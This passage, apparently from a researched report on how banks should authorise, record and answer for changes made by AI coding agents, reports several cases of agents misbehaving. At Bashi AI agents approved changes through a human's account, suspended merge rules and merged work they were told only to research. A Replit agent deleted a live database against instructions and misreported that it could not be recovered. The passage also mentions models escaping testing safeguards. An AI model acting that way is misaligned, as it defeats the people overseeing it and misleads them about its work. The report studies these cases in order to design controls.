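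The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". JPMorgan Chase had argued in July that firms should focus on attributing and overseeing agents' actions instead of using that label. In its replacement wording, the FSB warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approvals because banks routinely delegate authority to employees, often giving them more as they gain experience. A manager who thought of an agent as a promising junior colleague might promote it from writing changes to approving them. The agent's record of writing changes would be little guide to whether it could be trusted to approve them, and unlike an employee, it would not risk its career by approving badly.

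### What firms report doing

Firms are more cautious in practice than much of the discussion about autonomous agents suggests. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies of varying size and industry, some of them regulated. They rated each company from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice it had integrated into its work.

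Seven companies were at Level 1, where staff use AI assistants that the company provides. Four were at Level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs. One was at Level 3, where people direct several agents that divide a job among themselves. None had reached Level 4, where agents produce complete software from a general description, or Level 5, where they monitor and repair it on their own.

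No participant reported that an agent completed a stage of the pipeline alone. All the Level 2 companies required a person to at least verify the results, and one company in a safety-regulated field required two people to evaluate code. The Level 3 company also needed people to judge whether the agents' output matched what they had asked for.

Four of the companies had experiments that went beyond their everyday practice. At one, several agents together assessed the dangers of equipment malfunctions and drew up a table of safety requirements. The agents could do much of the task, but the company could not use the system for safety work. An approver would have needed documented limits on the system's behaviour, and nobody could provide them because its output varied.

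Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues relied on what participants told them and did not observe the work. They recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, so the companies may be more advanced than most. But a single participant from a large company may not know what a bolder team in the same company is doing. The study dates from May 2026, and some of the companies may have changed their practices since then.

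The FSB's draft describes one practice at some banks that comes close to a standing approval. These banks "certify" an agent by reviewing it, approving it for use within defined boundaries, and recording its status and permitted scope in a central register. Certification applies to the agent rather than to each action it takes. A bank that certifies a coding agent still has to decide which systems the agent may deploy changes to.

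The FSB also describes a large insurer that used an AI tool to write six million lines of code in 2025. About 80% of its developers adopted the tool. People could still have read all of that code before it went live. At 18 seconds a line, the pace of a 15-minute review of a 50-line change, this would take 30,000 hours, or about 19 full-time jobs for a year, which a large insurer could afford. The case study is about productivity and does not identify who approved the code.

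JPMorgan Chase's letter is a statement of policy that describes a framework the bank is building to support more advanced agents in the future. The bank acknowledges that firms do not yet apply many of these practices uniformly. It wants an identifiable person to own each agentic system, its approved use, its controls and the material decisions made through it. It treats this accountability as distinct from oversight, so the owner of a coding agent need not be the person who approves its changes. The letter also covers limits on agents' access but does not specify who at the bank approves a change to software.

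Among firms that have described their practice, Stripe has people review its agents' changes, and Morgan Stanley still had a colleague read the code where it had automated approval. Surveys of AI adoption add little about who approves changes. Allwork.Space's *Global Regulators Push Banks To Treat AI Agents More Like Synthetic Employees* (2026) reports that 52% of respondents in a financial-sector survey were adopting agentic AI, but a bank that uses an agent to sort fraud alerts would count the same as one that lets an agent deploy code.

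None of these accounts describes a bank, insurer or payment firm that puts agent-written changes into production without someone reading them first. Some firms may do this without announcing it, because publicity would invite questions from customers and supervisors. A supervisor could find out by asking a bank for its last 100 agent-written changes and the name of the person who permitted each one.

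## Enforcing and recording the permission

A bank could name the person behind each of those 100 changes only if its software had kept the agents within their permission and recorded every use of it. The signed approval for the payments screen does not prevent the agent from changing the statements program if the agent's account allows it.

Telling the agent to stay within the approval helps, but the agent may misread or ignore the instruction. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys 142 studies of security in AI-assisted programming. It finds that most defences rely on a model's judgement, and it lists enforceable limits on agents' authority as an open research problem. For deployment, though, a bank can build much of what it needs from ordinary access controls.

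### A separate account for each agent

An agent with its own account is easier to trace and restrict, and the bank can shut it off without locking out a person. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes an American consumer credit business that used agents to check new customers' identities. The agents ran on service accounts (accounts for programs) that had far more access than any one task needed. When the firm reviewed access, it found permissions that no job role justified.

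The review found no misuse of this access by an agent. Guda and colleagues argue that the excess access was still a control failure, because a regulated firm has to show that an agent could not have exceeded its mandate, and it cannot show that with a log of good behaviour. They describe a single deployment with confidential records, and its agents did not write code. The same objection would apply to a coding agent whose account could reach every program in a bank.

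The payments agent's credential, the digital key that identifies its account, should let it read the payments code, propose changes to the listed files and run tests. It should also expire soon after the job ends, because a thief can use a stolen key until it expires. A key that lasts a year may still work long after everyone has forgotten it. Only the pipeline should have the credential that deploys code.

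Agents also start other agents, which can spread access further than anyone intended. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that an agent should be able to use only the permissions that everyone above it in the chain of delegation also holds, and only until they expire. If an agent that can edit only the payments screen tells a helper to edit the screen and the customer database, the helper can edit only the screen.

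Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent may need to read customer records for one task and send files to a supplier for another, but it should not send files to the supplier after reading the records. Tallam therefore wants permission decisions to depend on what the agent has already done in the session. In a test of the design's core, each decision took less than ten microseconds, so the checks need not slow an agent noticeably. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with live agents.

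Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized U.S. banks tightened controls on AI agents after experimental OpenAI models escaped their testing safeguards and got into systems at the AI company Hugging Face and elsewhere. Four sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what their agents could reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two described tighter limits on agents' credentials and on the activities and systems open to them.

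Only one source mentioned limits on how long agents can keep working, so these limits may be much less common. The same source said banks were preventing agents from accessing passwords and records. The report covers banks' internal agents in general and does not show how many of those agents write code.

Common standards for agent accounts are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published in February for NIST, the US standards agency. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and NIST plans a demonstration project.

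### The audit at Bashi AI

If an agent works through a person's account, an approval from that account no longer shows that the person approved anything. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software for lenders. Manji is the technical lead of its three-person engineering team. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its controls, because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their confidential documents.

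Bashi AI's rule allowed a change into the main copy of the code only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed. Its agents had no accounts of their own. Manji ran many of them at once, mostly through an account that could approve changes, merge them and alter the rule.

Manji examined all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and compared the development platform's records with saved transcripts of agents' sessions. For each merge, Manji checked whether another account had approved the exact version merged and whether the tests had passed on that version beforehand, rather than assuming that the platform had enforced the rule.

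The rule stayed on without interruption from 3 October. Over the next two weeks, 263 changes entered the main copy, not counting routine updates by an automated program, and all 263 met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had filed it. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker of an agent's work. The platform recorded each of these approvals as an ordinary decision by the technical lead.

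Manji made some of the decisions on those 71 changes and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell. The other 192 merges rested on the two engineers' accounts, but Manji had no transcripts from their machines. One engineer reported using agents to draft reviews, then checking their findings and making the decision.

Agents had also been able to suspend the rule. On 29 September, one set the required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the rule ten seconds later. Similar suspensions followed under a recorded emergency procedure. Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 changes entered the main copy or production without the required evidence. Thirteen received approval afterwards and four never did.

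Instructions had not prevented agents from taking unauthorised actions. In August, an agent merged two pull requests after Manji had told it only to research and report. By early October, the team had written 45 standing corrections for its agents, and 35 of them existed only as text for a later agent to read.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people change the merge rules. Separate accounts are not enough on GitHub, which Bashi AI uses, because an account that can propose changes can also submit reviews. So the merge rule has to ignore agents' approvals, for example by requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people as code owners. If the firm needs evidence that a person made the decision, that person has to make it through an account that no agent can use.

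The team had not tested these remedies, and its agents were still working through Manji's account three days after the study period ended. The study covers one small startup. Its author directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and manages the engineers who answered the survey, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% is therefore a poor guide to how common such approvals are elsewhere, but any firm whose agents share people's accounts will have the same difficulty showing who decided.

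A standing approval would have made it easier to keep an honest record. The entry for a small fix could record that the pipeline deployed it under a particular manager's rule and that no person read it. An auditor might object to the rule, but would know what had happened.

### Checking the approval at deployment

A merge rule protects only the code a firm applies it to. On 14 October, an agent at Bashi AI took 58 seconds to merge seven linked pull requests into working copies of the code, which the rule did not cover. Six of the merges happened before the tests on their final versions had begun. The combined change of 1,325 lines later passed every check before it entered the main copy. A bank that counted merges into working copies together with merges into the main copy would have found six that seemed to have bypassed its controls.

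The last step before production is the most important place to check, because code that passes it reaches customers. Some firms also finish their testing there. Anthropic rebuilt its code storage system to handle more merges, and Manji notes that it moved automated testing to after the merge but before deployment. At such a firm, a record that stopped at the merge would leave out the tests.

A deployment program could check the payments fix in this order:

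1. Calculate a hash of the finished code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. Find a person's approval for that exact hash, or a standing approval that is in force for the system.
3. If the approval is a standing one, measure whether the change meets each of its conditions.
4. Confirm that the required tests passed on the code with that hash.
5. Deploy the code and record the result of every check, or refuse if anything is missing.

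Neither the agent nor the engineer who directs it should be able to edit this program or the list of approvals. Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* describes approval gates that use hooks, which are small programs that run automatically as an agent works. A hook can stop a mistake early, but if it runs on a machine the agent controls, it cannot replace a separate check at deployment.

The deployment program also needs the current version of each approval. At the firm Guda and colleagues describe, the compliance team stopped requiring an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents couldn't use the new policy until it was signed off, so they kept running the check. Internal audit found the problem, which the firm's monitoring had missed.

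The same delay could be more harmful with a standing approval. If the change manager removes a file from the approval on Monday but the pipeline doesn't load the new version until Thursday, agents can edit that file for three days without permission. A bank could avoid this by making reductions take effect immediately and requiring a second signature only to widen the approval.

### What an auditor needs to reconstruct a change

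Months later, an auditor may pick the payments fix from a list of changes and ask how it reached customers. Answering requires more information than the development platform normally stores.

| Question | What the bank should record | How a thinner record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent made it? | The agent's own account, the session, and the versions of its model and instructions | A person's account may hide several agents |
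| On whose instruction? | The request and the person who made it, or the task that lets the agent look for faults | The name on the pull request may belong to someone who only owns the account |
| What evidence supported it? | Each required test and review, with its result | A summary may show a pass although one test failed |
| Under which approval? | The person's decision, or the standing approval's version and the result for each condition | An approval "on one condition" looks the same as an unconditional one |
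| Does the evidence cover the deployed code? | The hash and time of every test, approval and deployment | A genuine pass may belong to an earlier version |

Bashi AI had several of these problems. On 1 October, a script recorded four merges as having passed their tests because it had read a summary. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth was merged before the test had started. Later that month, an engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fixed a related fault. The platform counted both as unconditional approvals, and the changes were merged without the fix.

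Outdated evidence is easy to overlook. An agent might finish its code at 10:00, pass the tests at 10:05, correct one more line at 10:10 and deploy at 10:20. The log would then contain a genuine test result for code that never went live. Comparing times would catch this, but it would miss a test at 10:15 that ran on some other version. Comparing the hash of the tested code with the hash of the deployed code catches both problems.

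From 28 September at Bashi AI, the platform cancelled approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests, about a quarter, because the code had changed after approval. Often the edit only combined the change with the latest main copy, but the new version still needed approval.

The records also have to be linked to one another. The credit business had logs of what its agents did, but its auditors could not trace them to individual customers' cases. The firm solved this by attaching a case number to every action, which meant altering and retesting every tool the agents used. A bank building a new pipeline can avoid that rework by assigning each change a number when it is first requested and requiring every later step to record it.

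Matching records by time is a poor way to link sessions. Khan and Kumar K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which one session had used another's work. A method that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of the pairs, because the typical gap was more than a week. They also found that 40 of 3,548 attempted file changes never succeeded, so a log of attempts alone will include some changes that never happened.

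### What a signed record can prove

An auditor also has to know that nobody altered the record afterwards. Khan and Kumar K S built a log in which each entry contains a hash that depends on the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. The log left out the contents of the agents' raw transcripts, including any passwords, and took up a fifth of the space. Someone who controlled the whole log could still rewrite it and recalculate every hash, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to internal audit or another party outside the engineers' control.

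A signed provenance record describes which source code a build system used and how it turned that code into a finished program. The build system creates the record and signs it digitally. A bank can use the signature to check that the record came from that system's signing identity and that nobody has changed it since, but the signature does not show that the program is safe.

On 11 May 2026, attackers got their own code running inside the release process of TanStack, a software project, and published 84 malicious files under its name. SLSA (2026), which sets standards for provenance records, explains that the files carried valid signatures. Their provenance records correctly named the project and the build system, because the attackers had used the real ones. A bank that accepted any file with a valid signature from the expected source would have accepted these files.

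According to SLSA, a build system that met its Level 3 requirements would have blocked the main route of this attack. At that level, one build cannot interfere with another, and code inside a build cannot reach the signing keys. Even then, the signed record would show only that the system had faithfully built the program from its source code. If the source code hid genuine card payments, the record would be accurate, but customers would still see the wrong list.

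The record also cannot prove that an approver understood the change, had the authority to permit it, or was the person using the account. If Bashi AI had signed its 71 approvals, the signatures would have proved only the undisputed fact that the approvals came from Manji's account.

SLSA has a separate type of record for source code history, which shows whether the merge rules were active, whether the change met the review requirements and which identities took part. A bank can set its deployment program to require this record as well, but someone still has to decide what the record must contain. Monitoring can also catch problems that the records miss. Both release runs that published the malicious TanStack files failed, so an alert for any release from a failed run could have exposed the attack within minutes.

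### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

When an authorised person suspends an agent, the stop command has to cancel the agent's credentials, hold its queued changes, and end the sessions of any other agents it started. Cancelling the credentials prevents new work by the agent, but the deployment pipeline would still release any changes already in the queue, because it uses its own credential.

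Short-lived credentials are a useful backup if the stop command fails. An agent whose key lasts 30 minutes loses access when the key expires, unless a program renews it automatically. A limit on running time, like the one Reuters' source described, also ends a session that everyone has forgotten.

A firm can sometimes narrow an agent's permissions, one of six interventions Tallam lists, instead of stopping it completely. If an agent's changes to the payments screen start to fail, the bank might let it keep correcting an internal log while engineers investigate. This works only if the agent has separate permissions for the two systems.

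Rollback restores the earlier program but may leave the damage in the data. Suppose a faulty change at a bank marks 3,000 unpaid bills as paid before anyone notices. The bank can restore the old program within minutes, but that program will read the same 3,000 wrong entries. The bank still needs to find and correct them, and a record of exactly when each version was live also helps with that.

The bank can only know that these controls work by testing them. Engineers could start an agent on a copy of the live system, give it several changes to deploy, and stop it halfway. They would measure the time between the stop command and the last deployment, roll back the deployed changes, and compare the data with a copy from before the test. If the agent deployed another change after the stop command, the bank would find out without harming a customer.

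Government advice favours this kind of preparation. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies advised organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan accordingly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (CISA, 2026, as quoted by TinyFish). Managers will also be more willing to stop an agent if the bank has engineers who can take over its work.

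## Who answers when a change fails

On 1 August 2012, engineers at the American stockbroker Knight Capital needed about 45 minutes to stop a program that was buying and selling shares by mistake. The firm lost more than $460 million. No AI was involved, but the failure began with a deployment that no second person had checked, and such checks are central to authorising AI changes.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

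The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was updating the program that sent its orders to the market so that it could handle a new type of customer order. Over several days, staff copied the new code onto seven of the eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on.

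The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. When orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept trading without a limit. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, costing Knight more than $10 million a minute.

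Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check deployments to this system. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. If each check had cost $100, the checks would have paid for themselves by preventing one loss of this size in every 4.6 million deployments.

The firm also missed a chance to find the fault before trading began. Its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that morning about an error involving the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse by activating the old function on those servers too. Rolling back a change helps only if the earlier version is safe, and nobody had tested this one for years.

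Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). The penalty was under 3% of the trading loss, which had already pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC charged only the firm, and Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

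Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A bank that responded to the hidden card payments by adding one test for hidden payments would make the same mistake.

### TSB's letter from its supplier

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did branch technology. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and TSB paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of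 British banks, jointly fined TSB £48.65 million, the Bank of England reported.

The PRA then fined Carlos Abarca, who had been TSB's chief information officer. Its *Final Notice* (2023) set the penalty at £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled early. TSB had hired SABIS, a pair of technology companies owned by TSB's Spanish parent, to build and run the platform, and Abarca was the manager responsible for that relationship.

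About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter saying it was confident that the platform was ready. Some tests were still unfinished, and the letter relied on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers. Abarca told the people deciding whether to go ahead that TSB could rely on the letter, but the board never received it. The PRA found that the confirmations were partly "forward looking statements of good intention" and that Abarca had not checked whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' claims.

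TSB's change had ample permission, but that permission relied on a supplier's account of its own work. A manager who relies on a coding agent's report that a job is "complete" takes a similar risk, since the Intel study found that agents made more than half of such claims before any check of the edits.

TSB had also moved some services to the new platform earlier, and those moves had gone badly. The PRA faulted Abarca for not ensuring that TSB formally reassessed SABIS afterwards. The equivalent failure for a standing approval would be to renew it every six months without looking at the rollbacks.

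### Replit and Amazon

Unlike the Knight and TSB failures, a failure in July 2025 involved AI. The software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software with AI. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the live database of the app he was building. It then wrongly reported that a rollback could not restore the data, which Lemkin later recovered.

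The missing control was the ordinary separation of development and live databases. The agent could reach the live database from its development environment, so only an instruction protected the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly, and the company began separating the databases automatically. Replit was not a regulated financial firm, and the matter ended there, as far as is publicly known.

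The Amazon case is harder to establish because the company disputes much of it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had called its retail engineers to a meeting about outages. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Fortune (2026) reported four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. A later Fortune (2026) article reported that the mention of AI disappeared from the note before the meeting.

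Amazon replied that none of the incidents discussed involved code written by AI, and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal page. Amazon's reply covers outages within a single week, whereas the note referred to a trend over months, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. But the evidence does not establish that AI-written code caused the outages in Amazon's shop.

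The newspaper's report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. The note may have described an existing practice or a narrower one. Because the rule is disputed, a bank should not treat it as an established precedent.

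Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, also had two outages in December 2025. eWeek's *Amazon’s AI-Written Code Keeps Breaking Its Own Website* reports that one lasted 13 hours, after Kiro, the company's coding agent, deleted and recreated an environment. Amazon blamed "user error" by the engineers who had let Kiro make changes. It called both outages "extremely limited", according to PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*.

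None of these four cases involved both an AI agent and a firm under financial supervision. No regulator appears to have published an enforcement case over a change that an AI agent made to a regulated firm's software. This is weak reassurance, because enforcement can take years. The SEC took 14 months to conclude the Knight case, and the PRA fined Abarca five years after the TSB migration. At that pace, a decision about a failure in 2026 would arrive in 2031.

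### The senior managers regime and reasonable steps

Regulators could fine Abarca because of the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Under the regime, a bank must give each of its most senior managers a written statement of what they are responsible for, and the regulators approve the people in these posts. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can look up whose area it happened in.

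To hold a manager liable, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a requirement in that manager's area, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. A separate conduct rule, the one Abarca broke, requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies. Both tests depend on what the manager did and knew, not just on holding the post, so a careful manager can avoid a breach even when a disaster happens in their area. The regulator will probably never act against a careless manager whose systems happen to keep working.

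The PRA's reasoning about TSB gives some idea of how the test would apply to agents. Suppose the chief operating officer is the senior manager for technology, and a change manager who reports to them signs the standing approval for the payments screen. The regime allows this. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. But the chief operating officer would want to be able to show that the change manager was competent and had enough time, that somebody tested the conditions, that reports on failures reached senior management, and that the bank reconsidered the approval after things went wrong.

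It is less clear which senior manager would have to show this. No post carries a prescribed responsibility for AI, and the FCA and PRA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that none was needed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mostly on the chief operations function, which is normally responsible for technology. It also doubts that the head of another business area could avoid responsibility by pointing to the technology or risk managers. On that view, the head of payments might have to explain why they accepted the losses an agent was likely to cause, even if they had never seen its code.

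The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes a hard case in which a manager approves an AI tool that did well in its pilot, knowing that it may behave unexpectedly and that the safeguards are imperfect. The tool cuts the time customers wait for a decision from a month to two days, and 95% of them get the same decision as before. It fails badly for the other 5%, who suffer as a result. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but thinks the point is arguable under the current rules.

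Much would depend on how the manager introduced the tool. If it went straight to a million customers, it would have harmed 50,000 of them. Releasing it to 5% of customers first, and stopping it after seeing the results, would have limited the number harmed to 2,500. A manager who skipped this simple precaution would have a much weaker defence, even though the tool and its error rate were the same. Gradual release is routine for software, so a regulator would find it particularly hard to excuse skipping it when an agent's code goes live.

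### What British authorities said in 2026

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and PRA were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess opaque AI tools and that worry about personal liability might be slowing adoption. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that legal experts also wanted this clarification.

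The same month, the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports seven recommendations. The firm expects the senior managers regime to stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI. Freshfields (2026) reads much of the review as preparation for a future in which customers and firms delegate tasks to AI instead of just getting help from it. The review's main concern is AI that deals with customers, for example on pensions or debt. An agent that rewrites a bank's own software raises the same question of delegation, but does not deal with customers.

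On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a republished briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas: treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The FCA had found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, according to a press alert carried in Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026).

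Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) reports that Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thinks the publication does little to clarify what the regulator expects. A threshold would certainly be more useful to a nervous manager than examples, but no single threshold could suit both an internal log and the program that moves money. The FCA could help more by taking one invented failure and explaining which of the managers involved had done enough.

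The FCA followed in late November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agentic products in financial services. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) summarises the reminder that firms' obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, so the agent cannot be blamed. Lawyers expect the FCA to start testing soon who can be. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports warnings of tougher supervision and enforcement after the regulator detected failings at more than 200 firms.

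### Executives who certify and engineers who give the task

Some executives answer for controls because they have signed a statement about them. The SEC rule that Knight broke requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's risk controls comply. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintended drafting error but still found the certificate defective. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error, so none of the nine signatories had read the wording carefully.

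Executives of companies listed in the United States also certify their financial controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. At a bank that uses coding agents, the certifying executive needs to know which accounting systems the agents can change and who is allowed to expand that access. Supporting signatures from colleagues provide little assurance if those colleagues don't know this themselves.

The engineer who gave the agent its task may also have to answer for a failed change. The UK regime's basic conduct rules cover most bank staff, not only senior managers, and require them to act with due skill, care and diligence. An engineer who gave an agent a colleague's password, or split a large change to get under the 50-line limit, could be held personally responsible. If the engineer gave a sensible instruction within the bank's rules, but the pipeline let through a change it should have stopped,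 the fault lies mostly with whoever designed or approved the conditions.

Firms do not always make this distinction. In its reply on the retail outages, Amazon gave two causes for the incident that involved an AI tool. An engineer made a mistake, and the company's systems let that mistake do more damage than they should have. People remember the phrase "user error", even though only those who run the systems could have fixed the second cause.

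### The objection that a named person is only a scapegoat

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation.

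A firm could easily create such a role for coding agents. Suppose a bank requires an engineer to approve 100 of an agent's changes a day, and the engineer approves one that hides genuine payments. The bank disciplines the engineer and tells its supervisor that it has dealt with the person responsible, but leaves the quota at 100. The next engineer will probably miss the next fault, so naming an approver has not helped customers.

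This is a serious objection to approvals that nobody has time to consider, but a weaker one to accountability itself, because people in the bank could have prevented the failure. One manager chose the quota. Another let agents submit changes to that system and could have stopped them. Accountability might change something if it falls on the people who can grant and withdraw permission.

Abarca's case fits this principle fairly well. The PRA describes him as instrumental in the decision to postpone the migration from its original date in November 2017, so he had shown that he could delay the project. He also vouched for the supplier. He was not the person closest to the technical work. At Knight, that person was the technician who missed the server, who would have been easy to blame, but the SEC directed its findings at the firm's missing procedures instead.

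Someone with the power to stop a change also needs enough information to know when to use it. When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw positions building up in one account. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. The staff presumably had the authority to shut the system down, but the firm had given them no guidance on when to do so. If a bank wants to hold a change manager accountable for a standing approval, it has to supply reports that would let them notice it going wrong.

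To avoid blame, an executive might also respond to this principle by giving the power away. If the change manager holds every permission, the chief operating officer can say that someone else made the decision. The senior managers regime limits this, because the written statement keeps the senior manager responsible for the area whoever signs the forms. Delegating to someone too junior to refuse would also be hard to defend as a reasonable step.

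Who answers for a bad change to the payments screen depends on why it got through. The table applies when duties are divided as described earlier, with the change manager signing the approval and the head of payments accepting the possible losses.

| Why the fix hid genuine payments | Who had the power to prevent it | What they would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The approval covered a file it should have excluded | The change manager | How they tested the conditions before signing |
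| The fault was of an expected kind, but cost ten times the accepted loss | The head of payments | How they arrived at the estimate |
| An engineer gave the agent a key that bypassed the pipeline | The engineer, and whoever let engineers issue such keys | Why they did it, and why nothing blocked it |
| Staff saw the fault but had no way to stop the agent | The senior manager for operations | Why the bank had never rehearsed a suspension |
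| The supplier changed the model without telling the bank | The supplier, and the manager who agreed to the contract | Why the contract did not require notice |
| Everyone acted reasonably and the fault was rare | Nobody | Nothing, but the bank still compensates customers |

The failure in the last row doesn't need a culprit. The bank decided to accept a small rate of failure in return for faster changes, and it owes its customers redress whether or not any individual did wrong. Punishing a manager for a risk that the bank knowingly and properly accepted would mainly lead other managers to refuse every request.

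### What the supplier and the insurer leave with the bank

If the agent came from a supplier, the bank will ask the supplier to pay. This affects many firms. A Bank of England and FCA survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In its October publication, the FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*).

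The TSB case shows that a supplier's failure does not excuse the bank. The PRA applied its outsourcing rules in full even though SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB. It also expected TSB to oversee SABIS's own suppliers, but TSB had checked little beyond SABIS. A bank that checks only the company selling its coding agent could leave a similar gap, because another company may make the model and a third may run the computers.

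Suppliers can still owe the bank money, but business software contracts commonly cap the amount at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. If a bank pays £600,000 a year for its agent and a faulty change costs it £5 million, a cap of one year's fees limits its recovery to £600,000 and leaves it to bear at least £4.4 million. The supplier may dispute even the £600,000, since the bank chose the agent's permissions and tests.

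A large bank might negotiate a higher cap, but it would often do better to bargain for terms that prevent losses, such as notice before the model changes and access to the supplier's logs after an incident. Whatever the cap, the bank keeps its duties to its regulator and customers.

Legislation does little to fill this gap. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so a bank could not use it to recover the cost of an outage. The UK government can designate technology companies that the financial system depends on as "critical third parties", which puts them under direct supervision. The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated, but the government had designated no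 companies by May 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Supervision of a supplier would not relieve a bank of its own duties.

Insurance may cover part of the remaining loss, such as customers' claims or the cost of restoring systems. A bank has to check whether its policies exclude losses caused by AI and whether they cover failed changes, because some cover only attacks. The insurer may also ask whether the bank followed its own approval procedure. If the procedure required a person to read every change, and the pipeline had deployed unread changes for months, the claim could fail.

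FCA rules forbid a firm to buy insurance that would pay anyone's regulatory fine, or to pay an employee's FCA fine itself. Insurance can still cover the cost of a legal defence. The evident purpose is to stop senior managers from passing the penalty to an insurer, which would give them less reason to check what a supplier tells them about a change.

### Reporting the failure

A regulated firm also has to tell its supervisor when a change causes serious harm, usually before it fully understands what happened. Under the EU Resilience Act's detailed rules, the firm must send a first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of that notice, and a final report within a month of the fuller one.

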